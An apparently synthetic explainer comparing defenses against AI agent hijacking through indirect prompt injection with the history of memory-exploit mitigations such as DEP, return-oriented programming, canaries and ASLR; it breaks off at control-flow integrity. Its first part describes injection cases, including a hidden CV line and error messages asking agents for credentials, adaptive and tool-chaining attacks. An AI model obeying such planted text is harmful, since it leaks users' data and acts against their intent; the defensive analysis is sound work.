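# Defenses against AI agent hijacking compared with the history of memory-exploit mitigations

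## Agent hijacking, memory corruption and the question that links them

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to do things like open web pages, read and send email, edit files or run code. Agent hijacking means getting an agent to carry out an outsider's instructions instead of its user's. The outsider usually does this through indirect prompt injection, by putting instructions into content that the agent reads while it works, such as a web page, a shared document or an email.

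Developers have built defenses that make agent hijacking less likely but don't rule it out. Engineers have likewise spent decades adding partial protections against attacks that exploit memory corruption, in which a programming error lets outside input overwrite parts of a computer's memory that it should never reach. Several authors now compare agent security with that history, though they draw different lessons from it.

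### How content takes over an agent

The model only produces text, and ordinary software around it does the rest. *AGATE* (2026), a paper on defending agents while they run, calls this software the "agent harness". The harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents into one long text and passes it to the model. If the model's output includes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the same text and passes everything back to the model for the next step. The text that a model can take into account at once is its context window, and after a dozen steps strangers may have written most of what is in it.

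David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate adds a line of text, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve the CV for interview. The model receives this line with the rest of the CV and may follow it. If the system also had access to an email account and a calendar, it could then send the candidate an interview invitation without any recruiter deciding to do so.

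The outsider need not be a criminal. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) described a developer whose routine queries to the Chinese cloud provider returned English text addressed to the AI agent running them. The text asked for the machine's login name, the address of the project's code and the agent's own operating instructions, none of which the queries needed. Alibaba Cloud described this as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The developer handed over nothing, and there is no evidence that any agent did. But the text arrived as an error message from a legitimate supplier over a properly certified connection, and outside content is rarely more trustworthy than that.

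An injection can also succeed without doing harm. In an account of its own defenses, Microsoft (2025) counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it affects security, for example by leaking the user's data or making the agent use the user's credentials in a way the user never intended.

### How a program comes to run data as code

Most computers keep a program's instructions and its data in the same memory, a design known as the von Neumann architecture. Both are stored as numbers. The processor holds the address of the next instruction and tries to execute whatever is at that address, even if it is data, such as a name that a user typed in.

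Normally, a processor doesn't run a program's input as code. But C and C++, the languages in which much of the world's basic software is written, leave it to the programmer to check that data fits the space set aside for it. If a program reserves room for twenty characters and the programmer forgot the check, a longer input overwrites neighboring memory. That memory may hold a return address, which records where the program should resume when its current subroutine ends. An attacker who can overwrite this address can make the processor resume inside the attacker's own input and run it as code.

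This overflow is one case of a wider problem. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defenses by Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, traced such attacks to pointers, which are stored addresses. A pointer can end up referring to memory outside the object it belongs to, or to an object that the program has already discarded. Either error may let an attacker read or write memory, and a write can corrupt more pointers.

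Some small devices use the Harvard architecture, which keeps code and data in physically separate memories. The processors in the sensors discussed in *Code injection attacks on harvard-architecture devices* (2009) cannot run instructions from data memory, so the classic attack is impossible, though, as the paper's title implies, other forms of code injection are not. General-purpose computers did not adopt this separation. Szekeres and colleagues also thought it infeasible to find and fix every memory-corruption bug in existing software, and unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages.

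So engineers turned to mitigations. A mitigation makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing the flaw. Four of them matter for the comparison with agents:

- non-executable memory, which stops the processor from running anything stored as data;
- stack canaries, secret values placed so that an overflow will disturb them and give itself away;
- address randomization, which changes the layout of memory so that attackers cannot know where things are;
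- control-flow integrity, a set of checks that a program jumps only to places its source code allows.

### Who draws the parallel

An agent's context window resembles the shared memory of a von Neumann machine. The window holds instructions and content together in the same form, and text that arrived as content can act as an instruction.

Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection in 2022, made the first comparison, which was with SQL injection rather than memory corruption. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, trace the idea from Willison through the security writer Bruce Schneier to the team behind StruQ, a defense that works by training the model. They describe buffer overflows, SQL injection, cross-site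 scripting (a similar attack on web pages) and prompt injection as one recurring failure, in which a single channel carries both control and data with no structural boundary between them. They list what fixed the first three and mark prompt injection as "open".

The link to memory corruption in particular became explicit in January 2025. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) made it the first of six analogies between AI safety and computer security, on the grounds that a language model's inputs are also its commands. In the same month, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), described hijacking as the latest form of an "age-old" security problem, the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft's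 Defender security products, drew the von Neumann comparison in *AI Injection Attacks* (2025), a post on a personal blog. Lawrence admitted to not knowing whether a language model with a Harvard-style separation is possible.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) gives the fullest version of the analogy, matching the two systems part by part. Shared memory corresponds to the shared numerical space into which a model converts all text. The processor's record of its next instruction corresponds to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each piece of text influences the next output. Canaries and address randomization correspond to classifiers that screen for attacks, and non-executable memory to an architectural separation of instructions from data, which the paper marks as "proposed". The paper presents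 the analogy as an explanation and does not use it in the proof of its impossibility theorem.

Microsoft's account likens canaries, address randomization, non-executable memory and its own version of control-flow integrity to measures that limit the damage after an injection has succeeded. Pant and colleagues instead liken canaries and randomization to screening, which is meant to catch an injection before it succeeds. I don't expect both mappings to hold up, and the choice between them matters because the record of canaries can only be a guide to the agent defense that works like one. David C accepts that buffer overflows and prompt injection look alike but warns that a language model, unlike a processor, has no inherent boundary between data and instructions for a fix to enforce.

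### The defenses, and how researchers score them

Filters and classifiers scan what an agent reads and block text that looks like an injected instruction. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model to prioritize instructions from the developer and the user over any in a document or a tool's result. Layered defenses combine the two, so an injection has to pass the filter and then influence a model trained to ignore it.

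All of these defenses are probabilistic. Each stops an attack with some probability because it relies on a learned judgment that can be wrong. Canaries and address randomization are also probabilistic, but they rely on a secret that an attacker might guess or discover. A deterministic control is a rule that hardware or ordinary code enforces the same way every time. Non-executable memory is one example, and a file permission can be another for an agent. If the harness can't access the payroll folder, no email can make the agent leak the payroll, however it is worded. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where possible, but notes that detecting injections deterministically remains an open research problem.

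Researchers usually report a defense's strength as an attack success rate, which can mean the share of test scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, the share of individual attempts that succeed, or the share of scenarios in which at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. CAISI showed how much these can differ in tests of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Across five hijacking tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the probability of 25 failures in a row would be 0.43²⁵, less than one in a billion, and the rate should have been near 100%. It was only 80%, presumably because in some scenarios the attack almost never works, however often the attacker repeats it.

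Attack success rates also depend on the agent's setting. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successful attacks in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With the safeguards, 57.1% succeeded by the 200th.

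Attackers can do more than repeat an attack. They can also design and tune one against the particular defense under test, which is called an adaptive attack. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute built adaptive attacks against the same Claude 3.5 Sonnet, developing them on some of a set of simulated office tasks and testing them on the rest. The strongest existing attack had succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments for which nobody had tuned them. A low success rate for old attacks can therefore mean that the defense is strong or that nobody has seriously attacked it yet.

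Newer models resist hijacking much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* (2026) relayed Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5: no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, and a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It is harder to judge whether such results will last, and the history of memory corruption is relevant to that question.

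### Two ways this could go

Researchers who know that history draw opposite conclusions from it. Williams-King and colleagues write that decades of work on securing C and C++ had little success, and they predict that attackers will keep winning against language models until more principled defenses exist. They argue that a defender cannot stay ahead when a new attack takes far fewer resources than a new defense. Pant and colleagues review the same mitigations and agree that attackers got past them one by one, but conclude that together the mitigations substantially increased the resources needed for exploitation.

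If agents follow the second reading, the result is a durable cost increase, meaning attacks need more money, time or skill even after attackers adapt. Persistence is the hardest condition to meet. Almost any new defense makes attacks harder for a few weeks, while attackers work out what has changed.

The alternative is that attackers change their method and attacks become easy again. Instead of injecting one command that a filter or a trained model would catch, they use a composition attack, a series of steps that each pass the defenses. Attackers responded to non-executable memory in the same way, with return-oriented programming, which runs short pieces of a program's own code in an order the attacker chooses. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) draw that comparison directly in *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents*. They tested agents whose tools were each harmless alone but could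 do damage in combination, for instance by moving a secret from a tool allowed to read it to a tool allowed to send messages. Without added protection, Google's Gemini Flash models completed between 72.9% and 84.5% of the harmful chains. Five scanners that inspect tools one at a time flagged none of the tools involved.

That zero is less damning because the tools contained nothing malicious to find. Some chains also began with routine-looking work requests rather than a hijack. The experiment shows that harmful combinations of permitted steps exist and that agents will carry them out, but not how much skill or time an attacker needs to find one in a real deployment. Whether combining permitted steps makes attacks easy again depends on that skill and time.

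Both outcomes can occur together, for different attackers. A job applicant who copies a hidden line from an internet forum cannot test it against a recruiter's filter, and will probably give up if the well-known lines stop working. A criminal group that wants a company's files can pay people to search for weeks for an attack that works. The same defense might stop the applicant for good but only redirect the group to other attacks.

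However, one kind of attacker can reuse what the other has found. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* (2026) drew on more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once, though some far more often than others. Certain families of attack worked across many scenarios and models. Those that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way around. The work that goes into hijacking a well-defended agent may therefore make it easier to hijack less protected ones.

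## Non-executable memory and return-oriented programming

To exploit an overflow, an attacker has to make the program jump to an address they choose, and that address has to contain code useful to them. Attackers used to send in this code as ordinary input. Non-executable memory stops code sent this way from running, but it doesn't prevent the jump. Microsoft calls its version Data Execution Prevention (DEP), and many writers use that name for the general idea.

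### What the processor checks

An operating system divides memory into fixed-size blocks called pages and keeps a table of what a program may do with each one. DEP adds one bit to each entry in the table. According to *Part 3* of Microsoft's guide to Windows XP Service Pack 2 (Andersen and Abella, 2004), Windows sets this bit on all of a program's memory except the pages that explicitly contain code. If the program jumps to a page with the bit set, the processor raises an exception instead of running the page's contents, and the program usually ends. Andersen and Abella admitted that a crash is not ideal for the user, but malicious code that runs and spreads could easily do more harm.

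Making data pages non-executable would achieve little if attackers could overwrite the program's existing code instead. The full defense therefore also makes code pages read-only, so a page can be writable or executable but never both. Engineers write this rule as W⊕X, for "write xor execute". Szekeres and colleagues judged it practical and low in overhead, since nearly all modern processors support these permissions in hardware.

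DEP is deterministic because the processor reads one bit and doesn't judge whether the code looks malicious. Injected code therefore causes a crash every time, even if the attacker rewrites it or sends it a thousand times. In CAISI's hijacking tests, by contrast, repeating attacks helped the attackers.

DEP blocks only the injection and execution of new code, and the people who built such defenses knew this limit. PaX, a project that developed one for Linux, aimed to make that technique unusable. It also listed two other things an attacker with control of a program's memory could do, neither of which non-executable memory prevents. The attacker could run the program's existing code out of its original order, or keep the order and change the data that the code works on.

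### From a Linux patch to Windows

By 1997 a programmer known as Solar Designer had written a Linux patch that made the stack non-executable. The stack holds return addresses and much of a program's temporary data, so attackers usually put their code there. PC processors at the time could not mark individual pages of memory as non-executable, so the patch relied on an older way of dividing up memory and left other data areas executable.

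PaX's original page-based design dates from November 2000. The operating system OpenBSD adopted W⊕X in May 2003 for several less common processors and that November for ordinary PCs, according to isopenbsdsecu.re, a site about OpenBSD's defenses. Microsoft released Service Pack 2 for Windows in August 2004. A few months earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Spring Speed Leap* reported that AMD's 64-bit desktop chips already had the execute bit, while Intel offered it only in its Itanium line.

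Even then, DEP did not cover most programs on a Windows PC, because by default it applied only to Windows' own system files and other programs had to opt in. This default avoided breaking legitimate programs that write new code while they run, notably just-in-time compilers, which translate a script into machine code just before running it. Such programs have to ask the operating system for executable memory, and in 2004 many did not yet do so properly. Coverage later improved, and Dark Reading's *Most Windows Applications Use Microsoft's DEP* reported that most of the 41 popular third-party applications Microsoft surveyed used DEP. A current Portland State University course page, *Memory Corruption and Exploit Mitigations*, shows the same kind of protection switched on for bash, a standard Linux command-line program.

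Programs that generate code as they run still need an exception. By 2013 every major browser had a just-in-time compiler, and Szekeres and colleagues pointed out that the generated code is briefly on a page that is still writable. The Honeynet Project's *Is that PDF so scary?* (2010) notes that DEP can't help a program that makes all of its own memory executable. The processor only enforces the permissions set for each page, so programmers have to set them correctly.

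### Return-to-libc

The way around DEP was already seven years old when DEP reached Windows. Solar Designer (1997) described it in *Non-executable stack patch*, a message to the Linux developers' mailing list about the patch's limits. Nearly every Unix program loads the standard C library, or libc, a large collection of ready-made functions, including one that runs any command it receives. The library has to be executable for programs to use it, so an attacker who controls a return address can point it at a library function instead of at injected code, and choose the data that the function will act on. This technique became known as return-to-libc. Solar Designer published working examples that August in *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* (1997).

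Solar Designer still thought the patch was worth having, though it was "by no means a complete solution". A return-to-libc attack depended on the exact version of the library on the target machine, and even on the version of the compiler that had built it. A wrong guess would crash the program. If a malicious web page crashed a visitor's browser, the visitor would probably not come back often enough to give the attacker many more guesses. After another programmer published new bypasses in 1998, Solar Designer replied that such attacks "require more time for the attacker to apply to a particular system", and that more administrators would therefore notice them in time.

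That claim was modest, and attackers' methods kept improving. Roemer, Buchanan and colleagues trace these improvements in *Return-Oriented Programming*, a later and fuller account of the technique. In 1999 John McDonald chained several library functions together on Sun's SPARC processors. Others had done the same on PCs by 2001, and in 2005 Sebastian Krahmer built attacks from short fragments of code.

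Intel and AMD changed their processors to support non-executable memory even though return-to-libc was already known to bypass it. *The Geometry of Innocent Flesh on the Bone* (Shacham, 2007) gives two reasons. Return-to-libc seemed weaker than injected code because it could only call one function after another and could not branch on a condition. The library's maintainers could also remove the functions that attackers found most useful.

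### Gadgets

Shacham's paper refuted both reasons. Its attack, which Shacham named return-oriented programming, runs fragments of existing code instead of calling library functions. Each fragment ends in a return instruction and is often only two or three instructions long. A return makes the processor take the next address from the stack and continue from there, so an attacker who controls the stack can choose which fragments run and in what order. A gadget is one or a few fragments arranged to do a small job, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory.

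Many of these fragments are instructions that nobody wrote. On x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, instructions vary in length and nothing marks where each one begins. Shacham compared this to English printed without spaces or punctuation, where a reader who starts at the wrong letter finds "dress" inside "address". A processor that starts one byte late likewise finds different but valid instructions. In the parts of libc that Shacham could attribute to named functions, 5,483 bytes had the value that means "return", about one in every 178. More than a third of them were parts of something else. Removing dangerous functions from the library would not remove these unintended returns.

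Shacham's program searched all 1,189,501 bytes of the library's executable code in 1.6 seconds and found thousands of usable sequences. Shacham then combed through the output by hand to build gadgets, which took longer. The resulting set could move data, do arithmetic and logic, request services from the operating system and, most importantly, jump to different gadgets depending on a result. That made it Turing complete, which means that with enough time and memory it can carry out any computation a computer can. Shacham concluded that the technique was "every bit as powerful as code injection".

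The demonstration covered one version of one library, but Shacham conjectured that any sufficiently large body of x86 code would contain enough fragments. He thought that fixed-length instructions would hinder the attack, because the processor can't start reading in the middle of one, but might not prevent it. Roemer and colleagues later built a Turing-complete set of fragments on SPARC, a processor family with fixed-length instructions, and other researchers extended the technique to several more processors, including the ARM family used in phones. Some proposed defenses looked for the attack's unusual pattern of return instructions, but in 2010 researchers published a variant that uses no return instructions. Szekeres and colleagues concluded that no policy can stop an attack at the point where it runs existing code, because the program needs to run that code too.

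### What attackers used in practice

Most attackers did not need all the capabilities Shacham demonstrated. A program can call the operating system to change a page's permissions, as just-in-time compilers must. McDonald showed in 1999 that a short run of reused code could make that call, after which injected code could run as before. *The never ending war in the stack* (Nader, Calvet and Fernandez, 2020) lists several Windows functions that attackers can misuse for this purpose.

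Roemer and colleagues therefore conceded that Turing completeness without injected code was irrelevant in practice on ordinary computers, and they credited attacks there to McDonald, Solar Designer and other predecessors. Turing completeness mattered on systems that never let a program change these permissions. They gave as examples the iPhone and the Sequoia AVC Advantage, an American voting machine. Researchers had used return-oriented programming against both.

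This makes it harder to say whether DEP failed. In McDonald's method, the processor never runs a page marked as data, because the mark has changed by the time the injected code runs. PaX's designers wanted a stricter rule that would prevent pages from being writable and executable at once, even at a program's request. Such a rule blocks the shortcut, but the attacker can then carry out the whole attack with gadgets.

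DEP ended the execution of injected code in programs that use it fully, and there is no reason to expect the technique to return. But injecting code was only a means of making a program do what the attacker wanted, and attackers found that they could do the same with code the program was already allowed to run. Roemer and colleagues blamed a "flawed, but pervasive" assumption that keeping malicious code out also keeps malicious computation out. A deterministic rule can work every time and still leave the attacker's goal within reach if it forbids only one way of getting there. Agents whose tools are each harmless alone face the same risk, because an attacker may be able to combine those tools to do harm.

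Return-oriented programming took a while to become routine. In September 2010, news outlets were alarmed by a malicious PDF that reportedly used it to get past DEP and address randomization. The Honeynet Project was unimpressed because the underlying idea was more than ten years old. By the time of the *Microsoft Security Intelligence Report* (Batchelder, Lambert and colleagues, 2014), return-oriented programming was a standard category in Microsoft's count of techniques from recent exploits against its products.

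Roger's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* summarizes a Microsoft assessment from the years of Windows Vista and Windows 7. Attackers had bypassed DEP and address randomization in browsers and third-party applications, but Microsoft knew of no remote attack that had done so against the services built into Windows. The absence of known attacks is weaker evidence than a failed attempt by a skilled attacker, but it suggests that a general method of bypass did not make every target equally easy.

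### What reused code still costs

An attacker who reuses code has to know what the target already contains, while one who injects code supplies the instructions and only has to get the program to jump to them. Shacham's gadgets came from the copy of libc in one release of Fedora Linux. Another copy would probably contain equivalent fragments, but not necessarily the same ones or in the same places, so the attacker would have to repeat at least part of the work.

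That work soon became easier. By 2011 researchers had partly automated the construction of gadgets, and Immunity Debugger, a commercial security tool, supported return-oriented programming. Roemer and colleagues wrote a compiler that translates a general-purpose programming language into gadgets, so attackers no longer have to think about individual fragments. The effort per victim also depends on how uniform the software is. Solar Designer's argument about guessing library versions was strongest for Linux in the 1990s, when machines differed considerably. When a company ships identical copies of a program to millions of people, an attacker who studies one copy knows the code in all of them.

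Besides knowing the code, the attacker needs its addresses in the running program. Shacham assumed that the attacker knew them. A return-oriented attack can often take all of its fragments from a single library, and their positions within that library are fixed. The attacker may therefore need to learn only where the library begins, which address randomization is meant to hide.

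## Stack canaries and address randomization

Stack canaries and address space layout randomization (ASLR) work only while the attacker doesn't know certain numbers that the computer chose at random, whereas non-executable memory stops injected code even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. Some agent defenses also work only while the attacker doesn't know a secret.

### The canary

*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) was a change of under 100 lines to a C compiler that protected return addresses with a canary, a value named after the birds that Welsh miners took underground. When a function starts, a program built with StackGuard places a canary between the function's local data and the return address. Before the function returns, the program checks the canary and shuts down if it has changed. An overflow writes one byte after another, so it normally can't reach the return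 address without changing the canary. If the canary were always the same, an attacker could include it in the input, so StackGuard picked new random values each time the program started.

Cowan and colleagues collected exploits that gave attackers control of eight unprotected programs. None worked once the programs were recompiled with StackGuard. Two of the flaws became public only after StackGuard existed, so it could stop attacks on bugs its designers didn't know about. But the exploits for two other programs, SuperProbe and Perl, had failed only because the canaries happened to change the memory layout. Both worked again after some adjustment, because they overwrote unguarded data rather than the return address.

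In December 1997, Tim Newsham pointed out on the Bugtraq security mailing list that canaries would not stop overflows into a function's other variables. A later design called ProPolice rearranged each function's data so that an overflow could no longer reach its pointers. *Breaking the memory secrecy assumption* (Strackx, Younan and colleagues, 2009) reports that the standard Linux compiler, GCC, adopted ProPolice in version 4.1 and that Microsoft's Visual Studio had included canaries since 2002. Canaries still don't detect a write that changes the return address without overwriting the canary.

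Canaries slowed programs only slightly, which helped them spread. In one StackGuard test, a compiler protected by canaries took 7% longer to run. Cowan and colleagues also built a stricter version that made return addresses unwritable while a function was running, so an attacker had no canary value to guess, but even its faster form more than tripled the running time.

### Moving a program around in memory

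The PaX project introduced address space layout randomization (ASLR) in 2001. Each time a program starts, the system shifts three areas of its memory by random amounts: the program itself, the libraries and other files it loads, and the stack. An attack that relies on fixed addresses then jumps to the wrong place and usually crashes the program. PaX considered the crash a second benefit because it makes the attempt visible.

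On 32-bit PCs, PaX could load the libraries at only 65,536 (2¹⁶) positions. The last 12 bits of a 32-bit address give a location within a page, which ASLR can't change because it moves whole pages. PaX also kept the first four bits fixed to avoid breaking up the large free areas that some programs need, which left 16 bits to randomize.

Linux, Windows Vista and Mac OS X had all adopted some form of ASLR by 2009, but they did not always randomize everything in memory. In 2013, Szekeres and colleagues found that most Linux distributions randomized the libraries but loaded the main program at a fixed address, because making it movable slowed programs by about 10% on average. An attacker could then take gadgets for return-oriented programming from the main program.

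### The arithmetic of guessing

Suppose each try has probability p of success and the tries are independent. The chance that one try fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k tries all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a defense lets through 1% of attempts, an attacker who can try 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. That probability reaches 50% at 69 tries and 99% at 459.

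This formula fits a secret that changes after every guess. If the secret stays the same, the attacker can cross off each wrong answer, and the chance of success after k guesses is simply k divided by the number of possibilities. PaX's design document gives both formulas. For 16 bits they produce these results:

| Guesses | New secret after each guess | Same secret throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
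| 16,384 | 22% | 25% |
| 32,768 | 39% | 50% |
| 65,536 | 63% | 100% |

Changing the secret only doubles the average number of guesses, from about 32,768 to 65,536, which is the same as adding one bit of randomness.

The PaX team thought defenders had more control over the number of guesses an attacker could make than over the number of randomized address bits. In its documentation, the team recommended pairing ASLR with software that detects and reacts to crashes, though PaX didn't include any.

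### Sixteen bits in 216 seconds

In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) tested how long 16 bits of address randomization would withstand an attack. They attacked the Apache web server on a 32-bit Linux machine with PaX's ASLR and non-executable memory. The current version of Apache had no known overflow, so they added one modeled on a real flaw in an Oracle add-on.

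To guess the positions of the stack and the library together, an attacker would have had to guess 40 random bits. Shacham and colleagues found an attack that didn't require the stack's position, which left only the library's 16 bits. Apache handles requests in worker processes copied from one parent, so when a wrong guess crashed a worker, its replacement had the same memory layout. In ten trials the attack took 216 seconds on average, ranging from 29 to 810. The expected network traffic was only 6.4 megabytes. The researchers concluded that on 32-bit machines this kind of randomization offered nothing more than "a small slowdown in worm propagation speed".

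The conditions favored the attacker because the two machines shared a fast local network and Apache was running up to 150 workers at once. Guessing would have been slower over the internet or against a server with fewer workers. Even if it had been a hundred times slower, the attack would have taken six hours on average.

Shacham and colleagues also doubted that crash detection would help. An administrator could hardly diagnose the problem within 216 seconds. Software that shut the server down automatically would let anyone who could crash the server take the site offline, and they cited an estimate that an hour of downtime cost Amazon about $180,000. If the software reacted only after ten crashes in a minute, the attacker could make nine guesses a minute and get through 32,768 in about two and a half days. But that is long enough for someone to notice thousands of crashes or install a fix,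 so slowing the attack may be worth more than they allowed.

### What 64-bit systems changed

"On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization" presents moving to 64-bit processors as the best solution, since they would probably offer at least 40 bits of randomness. With 24 more bits, an attack at the same speed would take about 115 years on average instead of 216 seconds.

Actual systems provided less. *Hacking Blind* (Bittau, Belay and colleagues, 2014) listed 28 bits for 64-bit Linux and only 16 for 64-bit Mac OS X. At the speed of the Apache test, guessing 28 bits would take about ten days on average and crash the server some 134 million times. Bittau and colleagues considered that impractical, and most public exploits at the time targeted only 32-bit systems. *Cybersecurity through Entropy Injection* (2025) gives the same figures for Linux and macOS libraries, and 19 bits for Windows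 10. Moving to 64-bit hardware therefore made guessing much harder on some systems than on others. It did not make guessing harder against 32-bit programs that people continued to run on 64-bit machines.

An attacker can also have far fewer values to guess than the number of bits in a design suggests. *Exploiting Linux And PaX ASLRS Weaknesses On 32 And 64 Bit Systems* (2016) lists a flaw affecting AMD's Bulldozer processors that cut the randomness by 87.5%, and an attack that bypassed full ASLR on 64-bit Linux in under a second. StackGuard's first release used 32-bit canaries, but their generator was seeded with the time of day, so an attacker who knew roughly when a program had started would have far fewer values to consider. Cowan made no claims for the method's cryptographic strength and offered to replace it with a better one.

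Canaries on 64-bit systems are much harder to guess outright than memory layouts. *Exploiting Interfaces of Secure Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2020) puts the entropy of the Linux kernel's canary at up to 56 bits, while the kernel's code can start at no more than 512 virtual addresses, or nine bits.

### Services that restart with the same secret

When a critic said in 1997 that canaries would be easy to guess, Cowan replied that an attacker had to make every guess on the victim's machine. A wrong guess would shut the program down, and after a restart "it will have all new canary values". That was true of a program that started afresh, but not of a server like Apache, whose replacement workers inherit their parent's canary and memory layout.

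Bittau and colleagues called their attack Blind ROP because it builds a return-oriented attack without a copy of the target program. It needs a stack overflow and a service that restarts after crashing. They tested it on 64-bit Linux against the web server nginx, the database MySQL with a vulnerable encryption library, and a small server written by a colleague, whose code they hadn't seen. The attack succeeded against all three within 4,000 requests and 20 minutes, and took only one minute against nginx.

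The attack was so fast because it guessed each secret one byte at a time. A two-byte secret has 65,536 possible values, but if the attacker can tell from crashes whether a single byte is right, finding it takes at most 256 guesses per byte, or 512 in all. On 64-bit Linux, Bittau and colleagues needed 640 requests on average to find the memory layout this way, compared with 134 million for guessing it all at once. Making the secret longer would have helped little, since each extra byte adds only 128 requests on average.

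Changing the secret after each crash barely helps against an attacker who guesses it whole, but it stops one who guesses a byte at a time, because anything learned about one byte is out of date by the next request. Bittau and colleagues recommended this as the most basic protection. Windows already did it for canaries and the main program's address, since it has no equivalent of Linux's copied workers. MySQL also got new secrets with every restart, but the attack succeeded because MySQL's default build left the main program at a fixed address and the bug could be exploited without touching the canary. The researchers said the attack would have failed if the program's address had been randomized too.

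They were less sure about making a service wait before restarting. One Linux security package proposed a 30-second delay, but a version of the attack tailored to nginx needed only about 1,000 requests, so it would finish in roughly eight hours, perhaps overnight when nobody was monitoring a small site. The delay would also let anyone who could crash the service keep it offline for much of the time.

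The attack also worked only on simple stack overflows, and it could fail if a load balancer sent successive requests to different machines. It was noisy because nginx logged every crash, though an attacker in a hurry might not care.

### Information leaks

An attacker who learns the secret through an information leak does not need to guess it. The number of bits then no longer matters, because a 56-bit canary is as easy to copy as an 8-bit one.

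Ordinary ASLR moves each library as one block, so an attacker who learns the address of one function can work out the addresses of all the others in that library. The PaX document warned that bugs which only let an attacker read memory, and which nobody had considered serious, might become useful for defeating ASLR.

For years the standard example of such a bug was the format string flaw, which can make a program print parts of its own memory. By 2008 these flaws had become rare, with 24 reported that year, or 0.4% of all reported vulnerabilities. Strackx and colleagues pointed to another source of leaks, the buffer over-read, in which a program reads past the end of some data and sends the user whatever is stored next. Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, was a buffer over-read.

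Attackers don't always need a separate bug to leak an address. Szekeres and colleagues examined six published exploits from 2011 and 2012, against software including Adobe Flash, Firefox and Internet Explorer. All six bypassed ASLR with a leak and non-executable memory with return-oriented programming. Each obtained the leak by using a memory write to corrupt a value that the program later read. None had to bypass canaries, since they took control through pointers that canaries don't protect. In five of the exploits, a script running in the victim's browser or Flash player could read the leaked address and adjust the attack as it ran.

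Researchers have tried to limit the damage from a leaked address by shuffling smaller pieces of code, such as individual functions or even instructions. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) counts this as a fix for the problem of one address revealing all the rest. But Szekeres and colleagues noted that an attack sometimes needs only one gadget or function, and a leak can supply that address too. Jacobs, Ammar and Volckaert (2026), in *On the Fragility of Memory Error Exploit Mitigations*, write that researchers took over a decade to show that randomizing code could not stop code reuse on its own.

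### Why layers can fail together

Two defenses with separate secrets look much stronger than one. A 32-bit canary often includes a byte that is always zero, which leaves 24 bits to guess. If an attacker must guess that canary and a 16-bit library position in the same attempt, the chance of success is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. In *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks*, Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues (2017) used methods from cryptography to develop a way to prove such bounds for combined defenses. They treat leaks separately, because a leak breaks the assumption that the attacker can only guess.

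An attacker's chance of getting past two layers is the chance of beating the first multiplied by the chance of beating the second given that the first has failed. When the same piece of knowledge defeats both layers, the second probability is close to 1, even if the second layer does well when tested alone.

Strackx and colleagues demonstrated this with a small server they had written to contain both an over-read and an overflow, running on Linux with ProPolice and ASLR enabled. The over-read returned the canary and an address from the stack, which was enough to defeat both defenses. They admitted that having the two bugs so close together was a little artificial. But both defenses kept their secrets in memory and relied on attackers being unable to read it.

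ProPolice made this leak easier. It places a function's buffers directly beside the canary to keep overflows away from the function's pointers, so an over-read reaches the canary almost immediately. Under StackGuard's arrangement, other values might have sat between the buffer and the canary and stopped the over-read early.

A leak can also weaken a defense that has no secret of its own, such as non-executable memory. Attackers can bypass non-executable memory by reusing existing code, but ASLR makes this hard by hiding the code's addresses. A leak can reveal those addresses, so much of the practical value of non-executable memory depends on keeping them secret.

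Jacobs and colleagues model an exploit as a network of capabilities rather than a series of barriers. They distinguish four things an attacker may need to know: where the code is, what it contains, where the data is, and what the data means. A bug that reveals one of these can make a second bug usable, and the second may reveal more. In this model, a second defense adds little if it hides only what the attacker learned while getting past the first. Control-flow integrity avoids this problem in principle, because it checks where the program is about to jump even if the attacker knows every address.

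## Control-flow integrity and attacks on data

Before a program jumps to an address that an attacker could have changed, control-flow integrity (CFI) checks that the program's designers permitted that destination. This check does not rely on a secret.

### Checking jumps against a graph

Abadi, Budiu and colleagues proposed the idea in *Control-Flow Integrity* (2005) because attackers had found a way around every mitigation then in use. They blamed this partly on informal reasoning and hidden assumptions, so they explicitly assumed an attacker who could change anything in the program's data memory at any time.

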